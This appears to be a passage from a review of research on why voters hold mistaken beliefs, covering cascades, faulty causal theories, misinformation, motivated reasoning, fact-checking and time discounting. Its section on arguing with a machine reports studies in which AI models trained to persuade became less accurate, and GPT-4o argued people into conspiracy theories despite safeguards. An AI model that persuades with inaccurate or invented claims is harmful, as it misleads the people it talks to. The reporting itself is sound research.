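| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

A viewer with five states of mind is therefore permanently wrong about one time in nine, although he could easily get more evidence. If the source had no motive to mislead him, he could do as well with four states. With four or more states, two viewers who follow the same rule and see the same reports can also reach opposite verdicts. To make the most of their memory, when the evidence is strong they must move to a final verdict only occasionally, at random, so a run of favourable reports may lead one to commit and leave the other undecided.

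In the model, people have a sensible reason for a habit that looks like stubbornness, but Liu and Miao did not test whether real people stop listening for that reason. They may just be bored or busy. The model also leaves out that a real viewer could write things down or watch a channel with the opposite bias.

### Theories with a part missing

People can also keep all the data and still misread it because their theory of what causes what is wrong. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews models of this problem. In one, by Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), people choose whichever rival causal story implies the better future for them, given the facts so far.

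Ambuehl and colleagues explain it with masks in an epidemic. One story, which is true, is that masks reduce infection. The other is that they make no difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person loses 10 points to infection if nobody wears a mask and 2 if everybody does, and that the bother of wearing one takes away another 2. People who believe the true story expect to lose 4 points if everyone wears a mask. People who believe the false story expect infection to stay at its present level even if they skip the bother. If 90 percent of people wear masks, the loss from infection is 2.8 points, so the false story offers the smaller loss and gains followers. If half do, the loss is 6 points, and the true story gains followers. The two balance when 75 percent of people believe the true one. If the bother of wearing a mask doubles, they balance at 50 percent.

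In this model the false story never dies out, because it does best when most people act on the true one. People would reject it if they judged stories by how well they explain the evidence. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) showed people pairs of rival explanations and let them consult charts of the data. Three in five consistently rejected the explanations that the data contradicted. When the data fit both explanations equally well, most people chose the one with the least bad worst case, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler assume they choose the most hopeful one. Another study, however, found that the model could account for changes in Americans' beliefs about protective measures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

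When Ambuehl and Thysen tripled the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, people did no better. Schumpeter blamed careless political thinking on the lack of personal consequences, but these people had something to gain and still could not tell which chart to check. The task was also easier than politics, since the candidate explanations and the relevant data were in front of them. In another experiment, people watched a three-part system 50 times and then did no better than chance at picking its structure from five options. People generally learn causes better when they can intervene themselves and when each effect has few causes, but voters judging national policy rarely have either advantage.

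Levy, Razin and Young (2022) used a similar idea to explain why simple political programmes keep coming back. Suppose that crime depends on both policing and youth programmes. The mainstream party knows this and spends 5 units on each, which reduces crime by 10. The supporters of a rival party think only policing matters, so they credit the whole reduction to the 5 units of policing. They expect that spending all 10 units on policing would reduce crime by 20, so they turn out in large numbers and win. In office, their policy reduces crime by only 7, because each extra unit of policing achieves less. Their estimate falls, their enthusiasm fades, and the mainstream party returns. It splits the spending again, and the rival's supporters go back to thinking policing is twice as effective as it is.

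In this model, people correct their estimate of how well the policy works, but never the theory behind it. To correct the theory, they would need to notice the youth programmes, and nothing in the data they look at prompts them to. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a study of seaweed farmers who failed to learn from experience about something they had not thought to pay attention to.

A well-documented wrong theory is that high interest rates cause high inflation. One study found that about 60 percent of Americans believe this and support cutting rates to fight inflation. The mistake is understandable, because central banks raise rates when prices rise, so people see the two go up together. Many also reason that firms pass on their higher borrowing costs. Central banks mostly don't act on this theory, so the people who believe it, unlike the voters in the policing example, rarely see it fail.

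Two people with the same causal theory can still draw very different conclusions from one event. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a candidate who could win through either real majority support or fraud. Suppose two voters both put the chance of fraud at 10 percent and think that either cause would be enough. Before the result, one is 90 percent sure that the candidate has majority support, and the other thinks it only 10 percent likely. After the victory, the first should raise the chance of fraud to about 11 percent and the second to about 53 percent. Neither has made a logical error, and good independent evidence of how people voted would bring their estimates back together if both trusted it.

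### Friends who exaggerate and sources that repeat

Most people hear political claims from people who want one side to win. Lee and Hsiao (2025), in *When Networks Mislead*, simulated 1,000 voters. About a third supported each of two candidates, and a third were independent. Over 500 rounds, everyone told their contacts how good they thought each candidate was, and supporters exaggerated in favour of their own candidate. Supporters trusted fellow supporters fully, independents half as much and opponents not at all. Independents trusted only one another.

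Supporters overrate their candidate because they add their exaggeration to an estimate that already includes everybody's earlier exaggerations. Under Lee and Hsiao's rule, two supporters who talk only to each other and always add 5 points each rate their candidate about 0.45 points higher every round. After 500 rounds their ratings are about 227 points too high, on a scale where the candidates' true values lie between 20 and 80. If each also listens to one independent, their ratings level off 10 points above that independent's estimate.

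This fits Lee and Hsiao's main finding, that putting independents in the best-connected positions limited the error. Voters did worst when one candidate was moderately better than the other. If the candidates are nearly equal, most supporters are better off with their own candidate anyway, and if one is far better, the evidence can outweigh the exaggeration. But the simulated voters are more gullible than real people. Hardly anyone would keep believing a friend whose praise had gone off the scale, and Lee and Hsiao acknowledge that real people adapt what they say and whom they trust.

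There is little evidence of a strong short-term pull towards popular combinations of views. Camargo's *Network-Normative Belief Updating in High-Dimensional Ideological Space* (2026) asked 1,194 people about ten policy issues twice, about two days apart. With answers sorted into three levels, about 73 percent of people ended with a combination of views that somebody in the sample had held the first time. When Camargo shuffled the changes between people, separately for each issue, the figure was only about 4 percentage points lower. Two days is too short to rule out a slower pull.

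Even honest friends can mislead you if they all got their information from the same place. *Correlation neglect* means treating related reports as independent. Suppose ten friends tell you that the bus tax will cost your family a thousand dollars, and all ten read it on one website that is right two times in three. If you at first thought the claim was as likely to be true as false, you should now think it is 67 percent likely to be true. If you count the friends as ten independent sources, each one doubles the odds until they reach 1,024 to 1, which makes you 99.9 percent sure.

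Then an independent report, as reliable as the website, contradicts the claim. If you had counted the website once, you would go back to 50 percent. If you had counted it ten times, you would still be 99.8 percent sure, and you would need nine more such reports to get back to 50. You could avoid counting the website more than once by asking your friends where they read the claim, but that takes longer than reading their messages.

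The same mistake would make a cascade much harder to break. A million people who followed the first two speakers add nothing to those speakers' evidence, but someone who counts each of them as a separate judgement will dismiss any contrary report. In Goeree and colleagues' experiments, people made the opposite mistake of trusting their own signals too much, and this was enough to break most cascades. Voters with no information of their own on a question have no such signal to trust, and the size of the crowd may be the only evidence they notice.

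## 2000 onward: from not knowing to being confidently wrong

Someone who hears one website's false claim from ten friends and counts it as ten separate reports becomes confident in it. Political scientists long paid little attention to this confidence and mostly treated both wrong survey answers and "don't know" as ignorance. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) separated being uninformed from being misinformed in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*. They called people *uninformed* if they have no belief about a fact and *misinformed* if they confidently hold a false one. If uninformed people guess at random, their errors roughly cancel out in a large electorate, but misinformed people often share the same error and have less reason to listen to a correction.

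### Sure and wrong about welfare

Kuklinski and colleagues surveyed 1,160 Illinois residents by telephone. They asked welfare experts which facts matter most to the debate, chose six, and gave about 300 of the residents a multiple-choice quiz on them. After each answer, people said how confident they were. On every question, most people answered incorrectly and most were fairly or very confident. Only 3 percent got more than half the facts right.

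The people who were furthest from the truth were often the most confident:

| Question | Correct answer | Confident, among people who were right | Confident, among people who were far too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American families on welfare | 7% | 47% | 74% (said 25%) |
| Average yearly payment to a family | $6,000 | 54% | 77% (said $18,000) |

People did worst when asked what share of the federal budget went to welfare. The correct answer was 1 percent, and 90 percent of people got it wrong. Even when Kuklinski and colleagues accepted 5 percent as close enough, nearly two-thirds gave answers that were far too high. The word "welfare" may explain part of this error. The 1 percent figure seems to cover only cash aid to families, so anyone who was also thinking of food stamps or medical care for the poor would have been right to name a larger share. But this ambiguity can't explain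 the mistakes about how many families were on welfare.

Most of the errors made welfare look worse than it was, and people who made such errors were also more in favor of cutting it. The survey doesn't show whether the belief or the preference came first. People may want to cut welfare because they think it is expensive, or they may guess that it is expensive because they dislike it for other reasons.

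A second group of about 300 heard the six correct facts, phrased as questions beginning "Have you heard that". A third group heard nothing about the facts. These two groups' answers on whether to cut welfare and limit it to two years did not differ detectably.

Kuklinski and colleagues then tried a blunter correction on students at Iowa State University. Each student estimated welfare's share of the budget (16 percent was the most common estimate) and said what the share ought to be. Half immediately heard the true figure, which was usually below even the share they had just said they wanted. Among students who did not hear it, those who thought spending was far above the right level were the keenest to cut it. Among those who heard it, this link disappeared, and they were more favourable to welfare spending overall. So people can use a fact if it contradicts a number they have just named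 and bears directly on what they want. The analysis included only 66 students, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

### How firm the wrong beliefs are

People who say in a survey that they are certain of an answer may be less certain a few weeks later. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked people the same factual questions twice, on subjects such as climate change, vaccines and government budgets. People who had been 100 percent certain of a correct answer gave it a probability of about 95 percent the second time. Those who had been 100 percent certain of a wrong answer gave it about 75 percent, halfway between certainty and a guess.

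Errors that no party promotes were about as stable. Some people were certain that electrons are larger than atoms, or that lasers work by focusing sound waves, and then wavered. Graham calls such answers "miseducated" guesses. A person asked about a claim against Donald Trump might recall a belief that the media are always inventing stories about him, conclude that the claim is false, and feel sure of it for the moment.

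An average of 75 percent could mean that everyone is moderately sure, or that half the people are still certain and the other half are now guessing. Graham's result therefore lowers the likely number of firmly misinformed people but doesn't show that there are none. The number also depends on the question. People who denied that global temperatures had risen gave almost random answers the second time, even if they had at first said they were certain.

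In 2012 three-quarters of Republicans and 44 percent of Democrats answered at least one of two factual questions about global warming incorrectly, according to an article published by Good Authority, a political science website. If each question had two possible answers, people guessing at random would also get at least one wrong three-quarters of the time, so the figure for Republicans is weak evidence that Republicans held false beliefs. Graham's explanation for the gap between the parties is that people tend to know the facts that suit their side and not the ones that don't.

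False beliefs that people hold weakly can still do harm in an election, because errors shared by many voters do not cancel out when votes are counted. But weakly held beliefs should be easier to correct than firm ones, and later research on corrections mostly supports this.

### Errors that cost their holder nothing

The two main explanations for such errors are that people protect beliefs they like and that they do not stop to think.

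Caplan calls his version of the first *rational irrationality*. Downs's voter decides how much to learn. Caplan adds that people also decide how carefully to reason, and that they reason carelessly where a mistake does them little harm. A surgeon might enjoy believing that he operates just as well when drunk, but the belief would ruin his practice. He can hold equally foolish beliefs about foreign trade without any such consequence.

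Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, gives a worked example. Suppose tariffs leave every citizen $1,000 worse off, but believing in tariffs gives each one $10 worth of satisfaction. If *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, a voter is better off keeping the belief as long as

$1,000 × *p* < $10

which is true whenever *p* is below 1 percent. Everyone then votes for tariffs and ends up $990 worse off.

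The condition depends on the number of voters. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, *p* falls below 1 percent once there are about 6,400 of them. With 1,001 voters, the belief would have an expected cost of about $25 and people would give it up. With 100 million, the expected cost would be 8 cents, so the same people with the same stakes would reason carelessly and keep it.

Caplan's evidence is a 1996 survey that asked 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans the same questions. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. 89 percent of the economists attributed that year's jump in oil prices to supply and demand, compared with 26 percent of the public. The public was also much more worried about foreign trade and about machines replacing workers. Bias from economists' high pay, secure jobs or party doesn't seem to explain the gap, because other people with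 high incomes and secure jobs thought like the rest of the public, and the typical economist was a moderate Democrat.

Jeffrey Friedman replied to Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), arguing that only people who know economic theory, or could easily work it out, and still reject it are irrational. He said most voters are just ignorant, because they have never read any economic theory or have tried and found it hard. The 1996 survey gives him some support, because the gap between economists and the most educated non-economists was only 77 percent as large as the average gap. Caplan's best answer is that ignorant people ought to be open-minded, whereas many voters are dogmatic on subjects they know almost nothing about. Graham's findings weaken this answer, since much of the certainty people claim does not last.

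If people indulge in errors because they lose nothing by being wrong, paying them to be right should improve accuracy. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, paid Americans up to a dollar for judging headlines correctly. The gap between the parties' judgements shrank by about 30 percent, mainly because people gave more credit to true headlines that suited the other side. The part of the gap that disappeared may have been indulgence, or loyal answers that people did not quite believe, but it may also have shrunk because the payment gave people a reason to stop and think.

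### Working to stay on one's own side

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied people who do stop to think. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students. They told the students to be even-handed because the students would later have to explain the issue to other students.

In one task, students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with the organisation that made it. The students who knew the most about politics chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

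In a second task, everyone read the same four arguments for and four against. Students rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. Those who knew a lot or felt strongly also spent four to seven seconds (25 to 50 percent) longer on each opposing argument. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to list what they had been thinking, and most of the thoughts about opposing arguments were objections. Afterwards the most knowledgeable third held more extreme views than before, about 27 percent further from neutral on affirmative action.

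These students spent effort to keep their opinions, which is hard to explain as mental laziness. Lippmann had suggested something similar about stereotypes. Taber and Lodge admitted that the behaviour is partly reasonable. A person who has thought about gun control for years has grounds to doubt a new argument from a lobby, and doubting it carefully takes time. It becomes unreasonable when no evidence could change the person's mind. Many of the groups they compared had only about 20 students, and earlier researchers had often failed to find that balanced arguments make people more extreme.

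In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues proposed that a voter loses nothing by being wrong about gun control but may lose friends, and even work, by disagreeing with his group about it. If so, we would expect people who are good with numbers to use that skill to reach the answer their group prefers.

To test this, they gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. For some people it described a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these figures:

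| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column shows the solution, which people had to work out for themselves. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so the figures favour gun control. Two tempting shortcuts, comparing only 223 with 75 or only 223 with 107, both give the wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half the people, so the correct answer favoured gun control in only one version.

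When the question was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. When it was about a handgun ban, answers split along party lines, and the split was widest among those who were best with numbers. Their skill seemed to help only when the correct answer fit their politics. If that is right, better math education would make political disagreement worse.

The finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers agreed the panel was suitable. They used the same numbers on five topics, including gun control. People who were better with numbers did better by almost the same margin whether or not the answer suited them. They also list ten earlier attempts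 by other researchers, of which one succeeded, six failed and three gave mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested 1,114 people on subjects such as masks and vaccines and found no real difference between Democrats and Republicans.

In the 2023 replication, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. Most of this difference remained after Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs about the policy. Party loyalty therefore distorts how people read evidence, but skill with numbers doesn't seem to make this bias worse.

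### Not stopping to think

Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased* (2019), asked which of the two explanations fits belief in fake news. They measured how readily people stop to think with puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say ten cents, but the answer is five, because with a ten-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

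The two explanations predict opposite results for false headlines that flatter a person's own side. People who do well on the puzzles should believe more of these headlines if people use reasoning to defend what they like, and fewer if people believe the headlines because they don't think enough. The table shows the correlation between puzzle scores and belief in such headlines.

| | Clinton supporters, false headlines favouring Democrats | Trump supporters, false headlines favouring Republicans |
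|---|---|---|
| First study (800 people) | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Second study (2,629 people) | −0.20 | −0.14 |

All four are negative, although the −0.08 is too small to distinguish from zero. People were also better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their side. Neither result fits the idea that people reason mainly out of loyalty to their side.

These are only correlations, and people who solve puzzles differ from others in many ways. A better test varies how much the same person thinks. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge headlines quickly while holding a pattern in memory, then judge them again with as much time as they liked. Given more time, people believed fewer of the false headlines, whichever political side the headlines favoured, and believed the true ones about as much as before.

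Thinking helps people reject implausible stories, and invented news is usually implausible. When Pennycook and Rand looked at the headlines one by one, people with high scores were more doubtful of the implausible ones but more likely to believe the plausible ones. Careful readers may therefore believe a false claim that sounds sensible, such as the slogan about the thousand-dollar bus tax.

The two explanations also deal with somewhat different tasks. Taber and Lodge's students defended opinions on long-running disputes about values, while Pennycook and Rand's participants judged whether an event had happened. A person may argue stubbornly for gun rights and still see that a story about a politician is invented.

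Most people can tell true news from false to some extent. *A light reanalysis of Pennycook, G., and Rand, D. G. (2018)* found in the data from the first two studies that even people with the lowest puzzle scores did better than chance, although a majority of participants accepted at least one false story. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news, and they were more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one. Too much suspicion may be as serious a problem as gullibility. However, these participants knew they were supposed to judge accuracy, while people scrolling on a phone are usually thinking about other things.

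In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) split about 1,000 Americans into two groups and asked one whether headlines were accurate and the other whether they would share them. The first group was 56 percentage points more likely to call a true headline accurate than a false one, but the second was only 6 points more likely to say they would share a true headline than a false one. For one false headline about migrants, 16 percent of Republicans in the first group thought it was accurate, and 51 percent in the second would consider sharing it.

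In a field experiment, the researchers messaged more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links from unreliable sites, asking them to rate the accuracy of a single nonpolitical headline. Over the next day, the users shared news from somewhat better sources. Such *accuracy prompts* have a modest effect. Pennycook and Rand later pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts cut people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10 percent. Prompts also don't address people who share a story because it hurts the other side, whether or not they think it is accurate.

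Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, modeled limited thinking mathematically. The simulated reader updates beliefs by the rules of probability but has three limits. It keeps only a rough estimate of how reliable a source is. It compares a claim with a few remembered examples, mostly vivid or often repeated ones, which would make repeated claims more believable. And it can follow a speaker's motives only so far. With no layers of reasoning, it evaluates only the claim itself; with one, it also counts who made the claim as evidence; and with two, it also considers why that person would say it.

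Madhyastha tested the model on 5,000 political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The error in the table is the average difference between the simulated reader's probability that a statement is true and the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false).

| Layers of reasoning about the speaker | Error on plain statements | Error on statements that report someone's claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.410 | 0.450 |
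| One | 0.408 | 0.510 |
| Two | 0.440 | 0.340 |

The reader with one layer did worse on reported claims than the reader with none. Told that a senator says scientists reject climate change, it takes the senator's word as weak support for the claim. Its error was slightly above 0.5, the error of a reader who gives every statement a probability of 50 percent. Madhyastha suggests that teaching people to notice sources, but not to ask about motives, could make them easier to fool. This is a hypothesis about people, because the test involved no human readers. The program identified reported claims just by counting words such as "says", and only 427 of the 5,000 statements were reported claims.

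### What corrections do

If people mainly defend their beliefs, a correction might make them believe an error more strongly. Nyhan and Reifler reported this *backfire effect* in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students a news article in which President George W. Bush hinted that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion. Some versions added that an official inquiry had found no stockpiles. Conservative students who read the correction were more likely to say that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who had not read it. The first experiment had about 130 participants, so the number of conservatives was small.

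Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing ones that bitterly divided the parties. No correction backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side. This is strong evidence that backfire is at most rare, a view Nyhan himself came to share. It also fits Graham's finding that few people are as sure of their errors as they claim.

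Kuklinski and colleagues' first experiment measured whether the six facts changed people's views on welfare, but did not ask afterwards what people believed about the facts. People may well have accepted that welfare took 1 percent of the budget and still wanted to cut it.

The effects of corrections fade at different speeds. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, where most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (Carey, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports that fact-checks about the pandemic made beliefs more accurate at first in the United States, Britain and Canada, but that the gains did not last, even when people saw several fact-checks. One possible reason for the difference is that people kept hearing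 a great deal of misinformation about COVID-19 after the experiment, so they heard the error more often than the correction.

People may accept a correction without changing their vote. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, corrected Trump's claims about crime and unemployment from the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before. In France, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) found in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* that fact-checking Marine Le Pen's statements on immigration improved voters' knowledge without reducing their support for her.

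This is not necessarily stubbornness, since people choose a candidate for many reasons and one wrong statistic about crime is rarely the main one. If party loyalty came first and the statistic served to justify it, correcting the statistic would change little. Corrections could matter more for ballot measures, where a single figure, such as the cost per household, may be most of what a voter knows. The experiments on candidates do not test this.

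### Arguing with a machine

A fact-check gives every reader the same text and answers the objections its writer expected. A patient expert could ask a person why he believes a claim and respond to those reasons, but few voters know an expert with the time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested a chatbot in this role. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence, then discuss it in three exchanges with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model prompted to change their minds. A comparison group talked to the model about something else.

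Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered two months later. About a quarter of them no longer thought their theory was probably true. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

Many conspiracy believers responded to evidence that addressed their own reasons, although the theory of protected beliefs predicts that they would be the hardest people to persuade. This suggests that some had never heard a good answer to those reasons. But most participants still thought their theory was probably true afterwards, and all had agreed to take part in a study, whereas people who distrust AI companies may never start a conversation with an AI.

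To test whether the same skill works for politics in general, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

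It makes sense that the two go together if listeners respond to the number of facts and cannot check them. Most people cannot check twenty claims during a ten-minute conversation, so a long list of evidence looks like a strong case whether or not the evidence is sound. A model that produces as many claims as possible will run out of good ones and start to include doubtful ones. The voter's shortcut of trusting a long list of evidence is reasonable with a human expert, who seldom invents figures, but less safe with a model trained to win arguments.

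Conversations can also shift voting intentions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American test, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The chatbots persuaded mostly with facts and evidence, and in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The experiments measured stated intentions, and in a real campaign opponents would also respond.

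These conversations shifted people's support for candidates more than the fact-checks of Trump and Le Pen had. This may be partly because a fact-check removes only one reason to support a candidate, while a chatbot can give a voter several reasons to switch and respond to whatever that voter cares about most.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth has an advantage over falsehood in persuasion. About 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. People liked the model better when it argued for the theory. A second conversation that corrected the first reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the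 model to use only accurate information made it much worse at spreading the theories, but a campaign that wanted to spread one would have no reason to give that instruction.

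## 2009 onward: why distant consequences count for little

Even voters who have the facts right must compare costs and benefits that arrive at different times. A city that builds a flood wall pays for it now, and the flood may not come for thirty years. *Discounting* means giving an outcome less weight because it is distant in time or uncertain. Some discounting makes sense, since money a city does not spend today can earn interest. But voters often seem to discount much more than interest would justify, and researchers disagree about whether voters are impatient or doubt that the benefits will arrive.

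### Two ways to discount

An *exponential* discounter takes off the same percentage for each year of waiting. If the yearly rate is *r*, a benefit of *A* that arrives in *D* years is worth

V = A / (1 + r)^D

A *hyperbolic* discounter is most impatient about short delays. For him the benefit is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

where *k* measures his impatience. If *k* is 0.25 a year, the value falls by 20 percent over the first year of waiting but by only 7 percent over the eleventh.

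Suppose a policy costs 40 now and brings 100 in ten years. The table shows how much each voter values the policy when the cost is due, and how much they would have valued it ten years earlier.

| Voter | When asked | Value of the cost | Value of the benefit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3% a year | When the cost is due | 40 | 74 | Yes |
| Exponential, 3% a year | Ten years earlier | 30 | 55 | Yes |
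| Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.25 | When the cost is due | 40 | 29 | No |
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.25 | Ten years earlier | 11 | 17 | Yes |

The hyperbolic voter changes his mind about two years and eight months before the cost is due. The exponential voter never does, because ten more years of waiting reduce the cost and the benefit by the same proportion in his eyes. A poll could therefore find sincere support for a future tax among people who will vote against it once it is close. A government with hyperbolic voters would do best to get their approval early and make the decision hard to reverse.

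A voter with no impatience may also refuse to pay 40 now for a benefit of 100 in ten years. Suppose he thinks there is a 9 percent chance each year that some government will abandon the policy. The chance that it survives ten years is 0.91^10, or about 39 percent, so he values the benefit at 39. If he is unsure how reliable governments are, his valuations can follow the hyperbolic formula exactly, because a policy that has already lasted ten years is probably backed by reliable governments, and each further year adds less risk.

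A single vote therefore doesn't show whether a voter is impatient or doubtful. The usual survey measures of patience have the same problem, as Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*.

### Relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared votes for the president's party with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. To avoid comparing counties that differ in other ways, they looked at how each county's vote changed when federal disaster spending there changed, after allowing for the national swing.

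Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 a person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Neglecting preparedness was expensive. Counties that had received more preparedness money later suffered less damage, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar saved about $7 within one election cycle and about $15 in all. The one-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a range from under $2 to about $13. An additional dollar would also probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

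The $15 figure already includes a 4 percent annual discount on future savings. At a discount rate of 25 percent, the return is still about $3.50 for every dollar spent. If the estimate is roughly right, even very impatient voters should want this spending, so impatience is unlikely to be the main reason they ignore it.

Healy and Malhotra found consistent results in their other checks. Relief won about as many votes when they counted the three years before an election as when they counted only the last year. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded relief paid to individuals, but not relief spent on things like clearing debris. The simplest explanation seems to be that a family knows when it has received a cheque but cannot see the flood that a levee prevented. Healy and Malhotra mention this possibility but did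 not test it.

### Judging a term by its last year

Voters also overlook much of the past. American presidential election results closely follow the economy in the election year, and growth earlier in the term makes little difference. Yet when Healy and Lenz (2014) asked voters how they judged a president's economic record, they said they gave roughly equal weight to all four years.

Healy and Lenz then showed people graphs of the economy under unnamed presidents, including Jimmy Carter's term and Bill Clinton's first. Carter's had more total growth and higher income throughout, but people rated Clinton's much higher because it ended better. News reports rarely give total growth over a term, so people used the recent figures without noticing that they had answered a different question. When Healy and Lenz gave them total growth, they stopped giving the last year extra weight. These voters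 cared as much about the earlier years, but they lacked the total, and few had any reason to calculate it for a single vote.

Voters may also give some weight to economic growth before the last year of a term. *What's the Half-Life of the Economic Vote?* (2021) estimates that the effect of growth on votes halves after about a year and a half and nears zero after five years. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion each year, the last year of a four-year term accounts for about 44 percent of the term's total effect and the first year for about 11 percent.

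A rule such as "is the economy good now?" makes discounting worse. Suppose a policy gives each voter $100 in the election year and takes away $140 two years later. The exponential voter values the loss at $132 and objects, while the hyperbolic voter values it at $93 and approves. A voter who follows the rule also approves, however patient he is. He may never punish the government for the loss, because by the next election it is two years old and the economy may be growing again.

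Richard Nixon won re-election in a landslide in 1972, and many people later blamed his economic policies for the high inflation that followed. *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns* (2014) reports that similar policies in Russia, Turkey and Mexico helped cause inflation and recession.

Campaigns have good reason to talk about immediate effects. "Your water bill goes up in January" describes a loss that voters can picture and that will almost certainly happen. Supporters of the increase can reply that it pays for new pipes that will prevent a shortage in 2045. To be convincing, they have to explain why a shortage is likely and why several future governments will keep paying for the pipes, which takes much longer than a soundbite.

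### Impatience or doubt

Jacobs and Matthews, in *Does Timing Matter?*, tried to distinguish impatience from doubt. In February 2008 they surveyed 1,067 American adults about Social Security, the public pension programme. Everyone read that the programme would run short of money, and that a modest tax rise and benefit cut now would prevent much larger ones later. Some read that the shortfall was 5 years away, others 10 or 40. Support for acting now was about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the shortfall was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away.

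Moving the benefits from 5 to 40 years away lowered willingness to pay by 18 points among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax revenue, but made no detectable difference among the others. This contrast came from the last of several analyses, which used one of three questions about trust in the government and one of three measures of support, so chance may have exaggerated it.

After a second round of interviews that summer, Jacobs and Matthews concluded in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012) that much of the bias towards the present came from uncertainty. People doubted both that the policy would work and that politicians would stick to it. The study found little sign of impatience. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews reported that telling people the reform was "a simple matter of bookkeeping" significantly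 reduced the effect of delay.

A later experiment in Finland, *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* (2021), found only a slight preference for quicker benefits, and trust in politics did not affect this preference. The evidence that people discount distant benefits because they doubt they will arrive is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

The American survey also shows a limit of both formulas, in which a large enough benefit makes up for any delay. In some versions of the survey, Jacobs and Matthews made later benefits larger, so that the rate of return was the same for any delay. This did not detectably change the effect of delay. People seem to have noticed when the benefits would come without working out whether they were large enough to justify the wait.

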